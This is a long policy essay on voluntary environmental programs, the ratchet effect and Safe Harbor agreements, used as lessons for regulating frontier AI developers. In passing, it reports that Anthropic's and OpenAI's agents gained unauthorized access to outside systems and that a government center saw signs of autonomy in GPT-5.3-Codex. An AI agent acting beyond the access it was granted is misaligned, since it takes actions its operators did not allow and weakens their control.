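In 1991 the EPA began its first big experiment with voluntary pollution cuts by asking companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The program was called 33/50 after its national targets, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both measured from 1988. About 1,300 of the roughly 8,000 companies invited took part, including many of the largest polluters. Each set its own goal, and the EPA could not penalize a company that missed it. Officially, participants received public recognition and technical help.

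Releases fell by more than half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the total included companies that never joined, and reductions were measured from 1988, so cuts made before the program existed also counted. A plant that released 100 tons in 1988 and 70 tons in 1990 needed to cut only 3 more tons to reach a 33% reduction.

Economists have tried to separate the program's effect from cuts that would have happened anyway. This is difficult because companies that already expect to reduce their pollution are the most likely to promise cuts. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied 123 chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and corrected statistically for the decision to join. They estimated that participation lowered releases of the targeted chemicals by about 28%. Participants earned a lower return on investment in the short run, but investors appeared to expect higher profits from them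 later.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two of the 17 chemicals that US law was already phasing out because they damage the ozone layer, and weighted the rest by their danger to health. On this measure, the program had not reduced emissions in several major industries. Khanna, who had helped write the best-known favorable estimate, then wrote one of the main studies against it with Martina Vidovic in 2007. Participants' releases had already been falling before the program began, and once Vidovic and Khanna allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect.

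The later work is more persuasive about the size of the effect because it addresses two obvious ways to mistake an existing decline for the program's success, but it doesn't settle the matter. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that participation did reduce pollution and that regulators inspected participants less often afterward. Companies that could expect more relief from inspections were more likely to join. The EPA had not formally offered this relief, but companies seem to have anticipated it.

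The 33/50 record is therefore better evidence that companies value lighter supervision than that they cut pollution to get it. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, inspectors eased off in return for reductions that would have happened anyway. Those reductions are then a poor reason to believe that the promise changed anything, though easing off might still be a sensible use of inspectors' time, since a plant whose releases are falling may need fewer visits.

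### Performance Track

In 2000 the EPA began a more selective program, Performance Track, with formal rewards. To join, a facility needed a good record of complying with the law and a working system for managing its environmental effects. It also had to promise improvements beyond legal requirements and report on them every year. In return, the EPA gave it low priority for routine inspections. Some members could also file certain reports less often and store hazardous waste on site for longer.

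The program had about 550 members when it closed, a tiny share of the facilities the EPA regulates. In 2007 the agency's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer published a critical series in December 2008, and the new EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, ended Performance Track in the spring of 2009.

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash reviewed the history of the EPA's Performance Track program in "Performance Track's Postmortem" (2014). They found that the EPA had never shown that the program made members cleaner, or even that members were reliably cleaner than similar nonmember facilities. Members stood out more for their interest in dealing with government and the public. Managers who enjoy working with regulators may also run cleaner plants, but the EPA had no good way to tell whether they did.

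The missed commitments are less serious than they look, because a facility that promises four ambitious improvements and achieves three has done more than one that promised nothing. Expelling every member that missed a target would teach the others to promise less. The deeper problem was that joining took work and brought only small benefits, so few facilities applied. Larger benefits would have drawn more applicants, but would have required the EPA to further loosen its supervision of companies it couldn't easily judge.

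The EPA had to assess hundreds of members, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could examine every volunteer closely. It also couldn't rely on the group's average performance, because one careless member among six would matter a great deal.

### Responsible Care and the value of expulsion

The US chemical industry ran its own program, Responsible Care, without a government partner. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to commit to codes of conduct on topics such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. For more than a decade, the program relied mainly on members' own reports, without outside certification.

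Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using toxic release data from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the work to others.

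Stephen Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds, but in a companion paper they estimated that membership had raised toxic pollution. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies may do better at voluntarily protecting their model weights, which they don't want to lose, than at preventing harms that mostly affect other people.

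A credible threat of expulsion can keep companies that want only a program's reputation from joining. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs. More polluting companies tended to join programs with no real prospect of punishment, but the forest industry's program, which expelled members that didn't comply, attracted cleaner companies.

The same logic applies when a regulator offers fewer inspections. In a 1988 paper, Winston Harrington modeled a regulator that divides companies into a trusted group, which it rarely inspects, and a suspect group, which it inspects often. Suppose complying costs a company $400,000 a year, the fine for a violation is $1 million, and inspectors visit 10% of trusted companies each year. A trusted company that cheats saves $400,000 and expects to pay $100,000 in fines, so it will comply only if losing its trusted status would cost it at least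 $3 million on top of the fine. Lighter supervision can therefore make companies behave better, but only if it is valuable and they can lose it. Performance Track's benefits were probably too small for this, and companies in Responsible Care rarely risked losing theirs.

### What a company gets for signing the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is backed by much stronger law than either chemical program, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign it. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. In the terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the mandate is certain, and companies choose only how to meet it.

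Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, and the European Commission says developers can rely on it to comply with the act's duties for models that pose "systemic risks". The protection is weaker than a rebuttable presumption, since by the code's own terms following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But a signatory knows in advance what kind of evidence the Commission will accept.

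Signing also changes how the Commission supervises a company. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers have to explain how they comply and may receive more requests for information. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that the Commission may seek access to non-signatories' models for evaluation more often. The Commission's AI Office helps companies comply, especially signatories.

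The benefit of signing a code of practice could be largest when a company breaks the law. The maximum fine under the act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times the top fine for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the fine, and Orrick describes adherence as a possible reason to reduce it. If a company of that size faces a 5% chance of the maximum fine, and signing would reduce the fine by a quarter, signing lowers its expected fine by $7.5 million.

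But signing also exposes a company to some of the risk that SB 53 attaches to detailed promises, because the Commission can check a signatory against the code's list of specific practices. A signatory that skipped a practice has to explain why it did less than it promised, while a developer that chose its own method can argue that it satisfied the act's more general language. In 2025 the Commission reduced this risk by saying that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies could therefore sign before they were fully ready without risking an immediate penalty.

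### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

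Meta still has to obey the act and prove that it does, so its refusal to sign the code was not the free riding that undermines voluntary programs. It gave up an easier way to prove compliance and perhaps a smaller fine, but kept the freedom to meet its duties in its own way. Some companies should be able to make that choice. A developer with a better testing method than the code's should not have to switch to a worse one to avoid suspicion, and if the Commission overwhelmed every company that refused to sign with questions, the code would be voluntary only in name. Still, the Commission initially knows less about a company that hasn't signed, so some extra questions are reasonable.

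xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety", and it objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Letting companies sign one chapter at a time has an obvious attraction for regulators, who would rather have xAI's commitment on safety than lose it in a dispute over copyright.

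However, a company's signature is limited evidence of its conduct. At the end of July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The next month it released Grok Code Fast 1, which led to the dispute over xAI's own honesty limit. The Commission could not fine anyone at the time, but a regulator that had asked xAI fewer questions because it signed would have reduced its scrutiny at the wrong time.

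### The first months of enforcement

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining these powers. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By August, the AI Office expected developers to have prepared their documents and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

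Some of the requests concerned how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not sent the safety requests to every developer because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

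This is the clearest sign so far that cooperation brings lighter treatment in practice. The companies that benefited seem to be those that talked to the Commission, though Virkkunen did not say whether they had signed the code. She also did not name the companies that received requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta faced more questions than its competitors. Dialogue is a sensible basis for asking fewer formal questions, because a regulator learns more from months of conversation than from a signature. But dialogue is harder for outsiders to check, and relying on it favors companies that can afford a large staff in Brussels.

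Rewarding familiarity can also reduce scrutiny of a company that has just had a serious failure. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' agents had recently gained unauthorized access to outside systems. If either company was spared a formal request, it escaped one kind of scrutiny just after that failure. The Commission may already have had its answers informally, but the law requires companies to answer a formal request and allows fines if they don't.

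*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall models. The publicly reported steps under the new powers have been requests and warnings. Nobody has yet seen the Commission grant the promised reduction in fines to a company for following the code.

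### The White House accord

The US government has made a similar bargain with much less legal backing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are two names for the same one-page document, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's terms.

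The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that models don't break into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the document, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

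The September text gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

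The dates are in an odd order, since a company may hire its auditor a month before adopting the standards the auditor will check. This could be useful if the auditor helps expose gaps in the standards, but it could also let a company write standards it already knows it can meet. Unlike the Illinois audit law, the accord as reported doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

The signatories receive no legal protection in exchange, since the accord doesn't reduce any penalty, replace any state filing or exempt anyone from a lawsuit. Their main gain may be political. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal approval for the industry to regulate itself after a run of safety failures. Regular meetings also give the six companies early influence over standards that could later become law. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed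 the EU code, are not among the six and could benefit from any delay in legislation without making the same pledges.

Segerson and Miceli's model predicts weak terms here, because a federal mandate looks unlikely. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier congressional report on AI. The administration announced no way to enforce its accord with the developers, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies still face other threats, including state laws, European fines and lawsuits, which may explain why they agreed to outside audits at all.

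Supporters see the light supervision as a strength. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Amodei both called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risk. The history of Responsible Care supports Pascal's doubts about promises without sanctions. But the accord is only two months old, and outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, could make it more effective.

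Much depends on which auditors the companies choose. Suppose Lab A hires a demanding auditor, whose report lists eight weaknesses, and Lab B hires a lenient one, which finds none. Both labs have kept their pledge, but Lab A now has a document that a plaintiff may obtain. Its choice of auditor has raised the cost of what it discovers (D) and earned it no extra credit. The White House could reduce this difference at little expense by publishing minimum qualifications for auditors, the scope of each audit and a list of which companies had met each deadline. It could also remove a company from the accord for failing to complete an audit. Removal would be mainly an embarrassment, but at present a company that misses every deadline keeps the same standing as one that meets them all.

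### Government access before release

The June 2026 executive order offers a narrower exchange, in which companies can choose to let the federal government examine frontier models before release. The framework was still unpublished in September, so the public could not compare what a participating company gives up with what it gets.

Giving the government early access to a model may be more useful than making a promise, because officials can look for dangers themselves. If they learn in October that a model can break into hospital networks, they have time to warn hospitals before its release in November. They may also know things a lab can't, such as which weaknesses foreign hackers are trying to exploit. The lab gets an expert opinion and may avoid a release that would later damage it.

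A company that volunteers its model for testing can also end up with evidence against itself, as OpenAI did when the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw signs of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. A competitor that never let the center test its model would have had no such finding to explain.

A workable exchange would need a deadline for the government's review, since a lab that volunteers could otherwise wait for months while its rivals release their models. It would also need a rule on how agencies may use the results. Agencies should be able to act on a serious danger, but they should not fine a company solely on the results of a test it invited. Companies should not be able to advertise a review as approval, because customers may then trust a model more on the basis of a review that lasted only a few days.

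### Which checks to give up

Regulators can relax paperwork more safely than testing. A large developer may soon have to send similar accounts of its safety practices to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. If all four accepted the same detailed document, a careful company would save a substantial amount of money and the public would lose almost nothing. A company that does well on outside tests could also file routine summaries less often.

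Rewarding volunteers with fewer model tests would be riskier. An inspector who skips a factory this year can often find a leaking tank the next, but nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them or a thief has copied them. New models also arrive so often that last year's good result may be weak evidence about the current model. A regulator could keep some unannounced tests for every company, including those it trusts most, and ease volunteers' other obligations.

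The regulator would need to set the rule for losing trusted status carefully. If Lab A lost the status whenever it reported a dangerous test result, reporting would harm Lab A more than Lab B, which had no status to lose. The regulator could instead withdraw the status when a company conceals a danger or releases a model without promised safeguards. A company that found a problem, reported it promptly and held the model back would keep its lighter supervision, while the regulator looked more closely at that one model.

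## When caution today brings stricter rules tomorrow

Even a regulator that trusts a company can use what it learns from watching it to write the next rule. If Lab A shows that it can run a strict safeguard cheaply, the regulator may require that safeguard a year later. A lab that expects this has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, the tendency to perform less well today because good performance would lead to a harder target tomorrow. It is part of T, the cost of the stricter rules that Lab A's caution invites.

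### Why a company hides what it can do

Economists first studied the problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a bigger one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice almost universal in economic planning and modeled how an enterprise weighs the immediate reward for better performance against the higher targets that would follow.

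Suppose a safeguard costs Lab A $10 million a year, but the regulator thinks it might cost several times that. Adopting it would bring Lab A $15 million of new business in the first year and none in the second, after the publicity fades. If the regulator sees from Lab A's adoption that the safeguard is affordable and requires it in the second year, Lab A pays $20 million to gain $15 million, so it does better not to adopt the safeguard at all. Other people then suffer $30 million of harm each year that the safeguard would have prevented.

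Now suppose the regulator promises not to require the safeguard in the second year, whatever it learns in the first. Lab A adopts it, makes $5 million and then drops it, so the public gets one year of protection instead of none. But a lab that would gain $25 million from adopting would have done so even with a mandate coming, and without the promise the public would have had two years of protection instead of one.

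| Lab's gain from adopting | Years of protection without the promise | Years with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million to $20 million | 0 | 1 |
| Over $20 million | 2 | 1 |

The promise is worth making only if more labs fall in the middle row than in the bottom row, and a regulator rarely knows whether they do.

The lab also has to believe the promise. Once Lab A has revealed its costs, the regulator can save the public $30 million by breaking its word and imposing a $10 million requirement. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner that can't commit to how it will revise its terms, and firms that produce less to avoid more demanding terms. In the two-period model of Tirole and Laffont (1988), the authority sees a firm's cost or profit, which depends on both ability and effort,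 so a capable firm can pass for a weak one by making less effort.

Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. In an experiment with employers and workers, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects that nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labor market. A worker whose employer raises the target can leave for another employer. A lab can't leave its regulator so easily, but its rivals can change its incentives in a different way.

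### Withheld technology and rivals' costs

Dennis Yao applied this reasoning to car-emission rules in 1988. According to Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), Yao showed that an industry that decides jointly how much to invest will spend too little on cleaner technology if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know what the industry could achieve. Analysts have accused US carmakers of underinvesting in this way in the 1970s, when emission standards were delayed by several years. California also postponed its 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars several times because few such cars were commercially feasible. Neither delay proves that anyone hid a working technology, since outsiders can't easily distinguish that from slow progress.

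Puller added competition to the model. A regulator announces a standard, companies invest in ways to meet it cheaply, the regulator revises the standard based on their progress, and the companies then compete for customers. A higher standard still hurts the company that innovated, but it may hurt its rivals more.

In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator that can't commit invests nothing, and society gets 83% of the possible benefit from regulation. If the regulator can commit, society gets 98%. With two competitors, commitment hardly matters, because society gets 99% without it and 100% with it. Neither competitor risks holding back, because the other could innovate and bring on a standard that hurts the one that didn't. When one company faces moderately higher compliance costs than the other, a regulator that can't commit may get more innovation than one that can.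 Puller warns that the results depend on the chosen numbers and equations.

Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it supported international limits on those chemicals. Smaller producers were far behind in developing alternatives. Whirlpool and DuPont had commercial reasons to want regulation, but the regulation also had a sound public purpose.

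In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California regulators research indicating that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) examines the same tactic in US health and safety standards, where companies sometimes seek stricter rules for their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Regulators that welcome a company's evidence for a rule should therefore ask who would profit from that rule.

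### The woodpeckers of North Carolina

The best-measured example of people avoiding a rule by making things worse involves landowners and the red-cockaded woodpecker. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a listed animal, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that harm could include altering its habitat. The woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and feeds in trees as young as 30. Under 1985 federal guidelines, a private owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, which meant losing roughly $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. A neighbor with identical pines but no woodpeckers could log freely.

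The government attached a duty to land that someone had kept in good condition. This differs slightly from the ratchet in the economic models, in which good results lead to a higher target. The effect on incentives is similar, though, because an owner who let trees grow old risked losing the right to cut them.

An owner without woodpeckers can log early, before they arrive. Let q be the chance that birds move in and the government finds them, L the value of logging at the best age, K what the owner could still earn with birds on the land (from selling pine needles as mulch, for example), and C the cost of cutting too soon. Logging early pays when

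q × (L − K) > C

If waiting to log carries a 10% chance of restrictions that would cost the owner $100,000, the owner should log now unless waiting would add more than $10,000 to the timber's value. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest protection was to keep land in a condition that protected species couldn't occupy, which it called the "scorched earth" technique. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, faced logging restrictions on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres because 12 colonies of red-cockaded woodpeckers lived there. He clear-cut potential habitat on the rest and began harvesting trees at about 40 years instead of 80.

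To find out whether Cone was typical, Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina. The US Forest Service surveyed each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners harvested 385 of them between the surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may fly up to 15 miles to find a new home. They then compared the plots, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees, site quality and the type of owner.

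A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being harvested during the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3% if there were seven, and 50.9% if there were 171, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Moving from low to high density also brought the harvest forward by 2.5 years when colonies were counted within 10 miles, and by 3.3 years when they were counted within 15. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes, as Cone did. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

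Lueck and Michael estimated that early logging removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable pine, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The upper figure would be a serious loss in a state with about 1,000 colonies. They couldn't say whether the act did more harm than good, because it also stopped owners from cutting trees that already had birds in them.

The evidence has weaknesses. The 5-mile measure showed a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance, perhaps because some of those plots were already under restrictions. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant. And most of the plots with many colonies nearby were in one region, the Sandhills, so some unmeasured feature of that region could explain part of the difference. But other research has reached similar conclusions. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation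 Incentives* (2007), from a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, counts four studies that found the act led private owners to manage their land in ways that hurt conservation.

### Safe Harbor Agreements

The US Fish and Wildlife Service introduced a remedy in the Sandhills in 1995. In a Safe Harbor Agreement, the owner and the agency first record a baseline, meaning the animals or habitat already on the land. The owner agrees to improve conditions for the species, and the agency promises that any additional animals will bring no additional restrictions. Suppose a forest has two colonies when the owner signs and five when the agreement nears its end. The owner must still protect habitat for two, but may log the rest. (This baseline sets one owner's duties and has nothing to do with dividing a common limit among competitors.)

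The agreement removes the owner's risk from new birds, so q falls to zero for them, but the owner's existing duties remain. The government gives up little, since it loses only the power to restrict land where the birds might never have settled without the agreement.

By 2001 the agency had also set up statewide programs in South Carolina, Texas and Georgia. Lueck and Michael's *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004) uses a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners, covering 1993 to 1997, to test whether owners still logged early. It finds little evidence that they did. In one comparison, high woodpecker density brought the harvest forward by about 0.7 years, compared with two years in the 1980s data, and the newer effect was not statistically significant. The change can't be credited to Safe Harbor alone, because in 1992 the agency had already begun to halve the acreage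 required for each colony. The survey also recorded less about the trees, so it could have missed a real effect.

The fear also persisted. When the agency announced in 2006 that it was mapping woodpecker habitat in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, residents cut down mature pines before it could finish, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

The woodpecker has recovered somewhat. Biologists estimated about 4,700 colonies nationwide in 1995, and News From The States reports a federal estimate of around 7,800 clusters, a roughly similar unit, as of 2020. The government moved the bird from "endangered" to the less serious "threatened" category in 2024. But nearly four-fifths of the colonies in 1995 were on public land, where private landowners' incentives did not apply, so the national total is weak evidence of what the agreements achieved.

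In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service merged Safe Harbor Agreements with a similar program for species that might need protection later. Of the 69 permits it had issued under that second program, 62 were still in use. Under the merged version, called a conservation benefit agreement, landowners can choose whether to keep the right to return their land to its baseline. The agency hoped to persuade more landowners to take part, according to its *Interior Department Finalizes Action to Strengthen Endangered Species Act* (2024). Applicants had long complained about how much time and money the agreements took to negotiate.

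These promises can keep the government from responding when the facts change. Suppose a disease kills most of the woodpeckers on public land, and the extra colonies on private land become essential to the species. The owners could still log down to their baselines. The rule in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2024) partly addresses this problem. While an owner follows the agreement, the agency can't demand new measures without the owner's consent, but it can revoke the permit if continuing the permitted activity would appreciably reduce the species' chance of surviving and recovering in the wild. It must first try alternatives such as moving the animals, buying the land or paying the owner not to log. When a permit expires, the agency judges any renewal under the law in force at that time.

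The government can also make an assurance less valuable by weakening the rule it protects owners from. The Interior Department has announced that it will no longer treat habitat destruction as direct harm to a species, according to News From The States. Owners have less reason to log early as a result, but also less reason to sign an agreement that protects them from restrictions they no longer expect.

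### One lab or every lab

A regulator that learns from Lab A's safeguard could require it of Lab A alone or of every frontier developer. Lab A could also become the only lab required to keep the safeguard if it promises it in its framework, or if a lawsuit or government contract singles it out.

Suppose the safeguard costs Lab A $10 million a year and would cost Lab B, which has done no work on it, $30 million. A rule that covers only Lab A makes it pay $10 million that its rival doesn't, but a rule that covers both labs costs Lab B more. Lab B may then raise its prices. If Lab A earns an extra $15 million from customers who switch, it ends up $5 million better off than it would be with no rule, so it has a reason to show the regulator how well its safeguard works.

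So far, most AI rules of this kind have covered every large developer, as the state requirements for safety frameworks do. OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during development fits Puller's model, because OpenAI already pays for such monitoring and the rule would make any competitor without it pay too. The request is equally consistent with a sincere belief in monitoring. There is no well-documented case of a lab hiding a safeguard to avoid a mandate, though a lab that did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

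A common rule helps Lab A less if Lab B can copy the safeguard. In Puller's two-company example, investment falls by half when 40% of a new technology leaks to the rival, and to zero when 80% does. AI researchers often publish their methods and move between companies, so leakage could be high. The public benefits when safety techniques spread, so a government shouldn't encourage labs to keep them secret just to preserve an incentive. It could instead fund some of the research, as Puller suggests for monopolies. A common rule also doesn't help a lab whose rivals can run its safeguard more cheaply than it can.

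### An assurance for AI developers

Agreements like the wildlife ones might protect a lab that fears being singled out. This is an inference from the woodpecker case, and none of the state AI acts contains a promise like the one in those agreements.

| | Wildlife agreement | Possible AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting duty | Animals or habitat present at signing | Safeguards the law already requires |
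| What the volunteer adds | Better habitat | Extra tests, monitoring or waiting time |
| What the agency promises | No new measures without consent | No new duty for this lab alone because of the extra safeguards |
| What the volunteer may undo | Improvements above the baseline | Extra safeguards, after 30 days' notice |
| Duration | Long enough to benefit the species | One year, or until the lab trains a much more capable model |
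| What ends it early | A serious threat to the species' survival | Strong new evidence of danger, or concealment by the lab |

Suppose the law requires five tests and Lab A volunteers to run ten. For a year, the agency couldn't make the extra five mandatory for Lab A alone, and it wouldn't treat dropping them as a violation if the lab gave notice. It could still require all ten of every large developer, ideally with several months' warning. Promising never to do so would waste what the agency had learned from Lab A. A rule that applied to every large developer also wouldn't leave Lab A worse off than rivals with similar costs.

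Allowing a return to the baseline calls for more caution in AI than in forestry. An owner who logs back down to two colonies leaves the forest roughly as it was at signing. But if Lab A drops its extra tests after training a much stronger model, the risk may be far greater than when it signed. The baseline should therefore record how dangerous the lab's models were at signing as well as which safeguards it used, and the lab should be free to drop a measure only for models no more dangerous than those. Checking this would be harder than counting birds, since labs and outside experts already disagree about what a model can do.

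The parties should agree in advance on the evidence that would end the assurance. It could include an attack that got past the legally required safeguards, or a test showing that the model had reached a new level of danger specified in the agreement. Promptly reporting such a test shouldn't count as misconduct, but the agency should then be able to impose whatever safeguards the new danger calls for. Under a related type of wildlife permit, the wildlife agency has to prove that unforeseen circumstances exist. An AI agency could have the same burden, but it should be able to act first and prove its case within, say, two weeks, because a model can spread much faster than a forest owner can log. It also shouldn't have to offer payment before acting, or a lab could demand money to keep a dangerous model under control.

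Even a well-written assurance would bind only the agency that signed it. Congress could still change the law, another state could impose its own rule, and an injured person could sue. In the first example, stricter rules cost Lab A $10 million (T). If $6 million of that came from the agency's power to single it out, an assurance could save the lab at most $6 million, a tenth of the $60 million it lost to competitors.

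## Credit for restraint shown before a rule exists

An assurance can protect Lab A from duties aimed at it alone, but a limit on every lab can still penalize Lab A for its caution. Whether it does depends on the baseline, the past level of activity from which the limit is measured.

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each use 100 units of computing power to develop new models. Lab A grows worried about safety and cuts its use to 60. Congress then orders every lab to use 20% less than it did last year. Lab A may now use 48 units and Lab B may use 80. Lab B is allowed two-thirds more computing power only because Lab A cut back before the rule existed.

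This is grandfathering, or allocating permitted activity in proportion to past activity. Congress could instead give companies early-action credit for reductions they made before the rule applied. The simplest way is to measure reductions from the year before, when both labs used 100.

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below last year's use | 48 | 80 | 128 |
| 20% below the year before | 80 | 80 | 160 |
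| Equal shares of the original total | 64 | 64 | 128 |

Counting from the earlier year treats the labs equally but lets them use 25% more compute in total. Keeping the total at 128 units and splitting it evenly takes 16 units from Lab B. Credit for restraint therefore either loosens the limit, which exposes the public to more risk, or reduces a rival's share. Lab B will object that it broke no law by using 100 units. Lab A can answer that Lab B had a 40-unit advantage for a year.

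### The rush to build a record

Grandfathering also gives labs a reason to use more before the rule arrives. Suppose each lab will be allowed 80% of its base-year use for n years, each permitted unit is worth v a year, and an extra unit in the base year costs c more than the work it does is worth. Wasting that unit pays if

c < 0.8 × n × v

If c is $10 million, v is $5 million and the rule lasts four years, a lab spends $10 million to gain $16 million. The lab probably would not run chips without a purpose, but it might approve experiments it had earlier rejected.

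Fishery regulators face this problem when they set a total catch and divide it among boats according to past landings, as they often do. Owners who see such a program coming can fish harder to earn a larger share, which depletes the stock just when the regulator wants to protect it. US fishery councils respond by announcing a "control date", after which catches may not count toward a boat's share.

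The council for the Pacific coast chose November 6, 2003, as the control date for its trawl fishery, but the quota program did not begin until 2011. Some businesses that had relied on later catches sued. A federal judge told the government to reconsider, the government kept the old dates, and an appeals court upheld them in 2016. An early control date stops businesses from rushing to catch more fish to earn quota, but it becomes harder to defend as the industry changes.

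Alaska's halibut program, which began in 1995, based each owner's quota on their best five years of catch from 1984 to 1990. A similar rule would help Lab A without anyone having to judge its motives. If its use over three years was 100, 100 and 60, and the law counted only the two highest years, its baseline would be 100. A lab whose use fell because it ran short of money would benefit too.

Neither device transfers easily to AI, because compute grows so fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. If a lab growing fourfold a year and one growing threefold both use 100 units of compute now, they used 25 and 33 units a year ago. A limit 20% below last year's level would force both to cut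 their use by roughly three-quarters or more.

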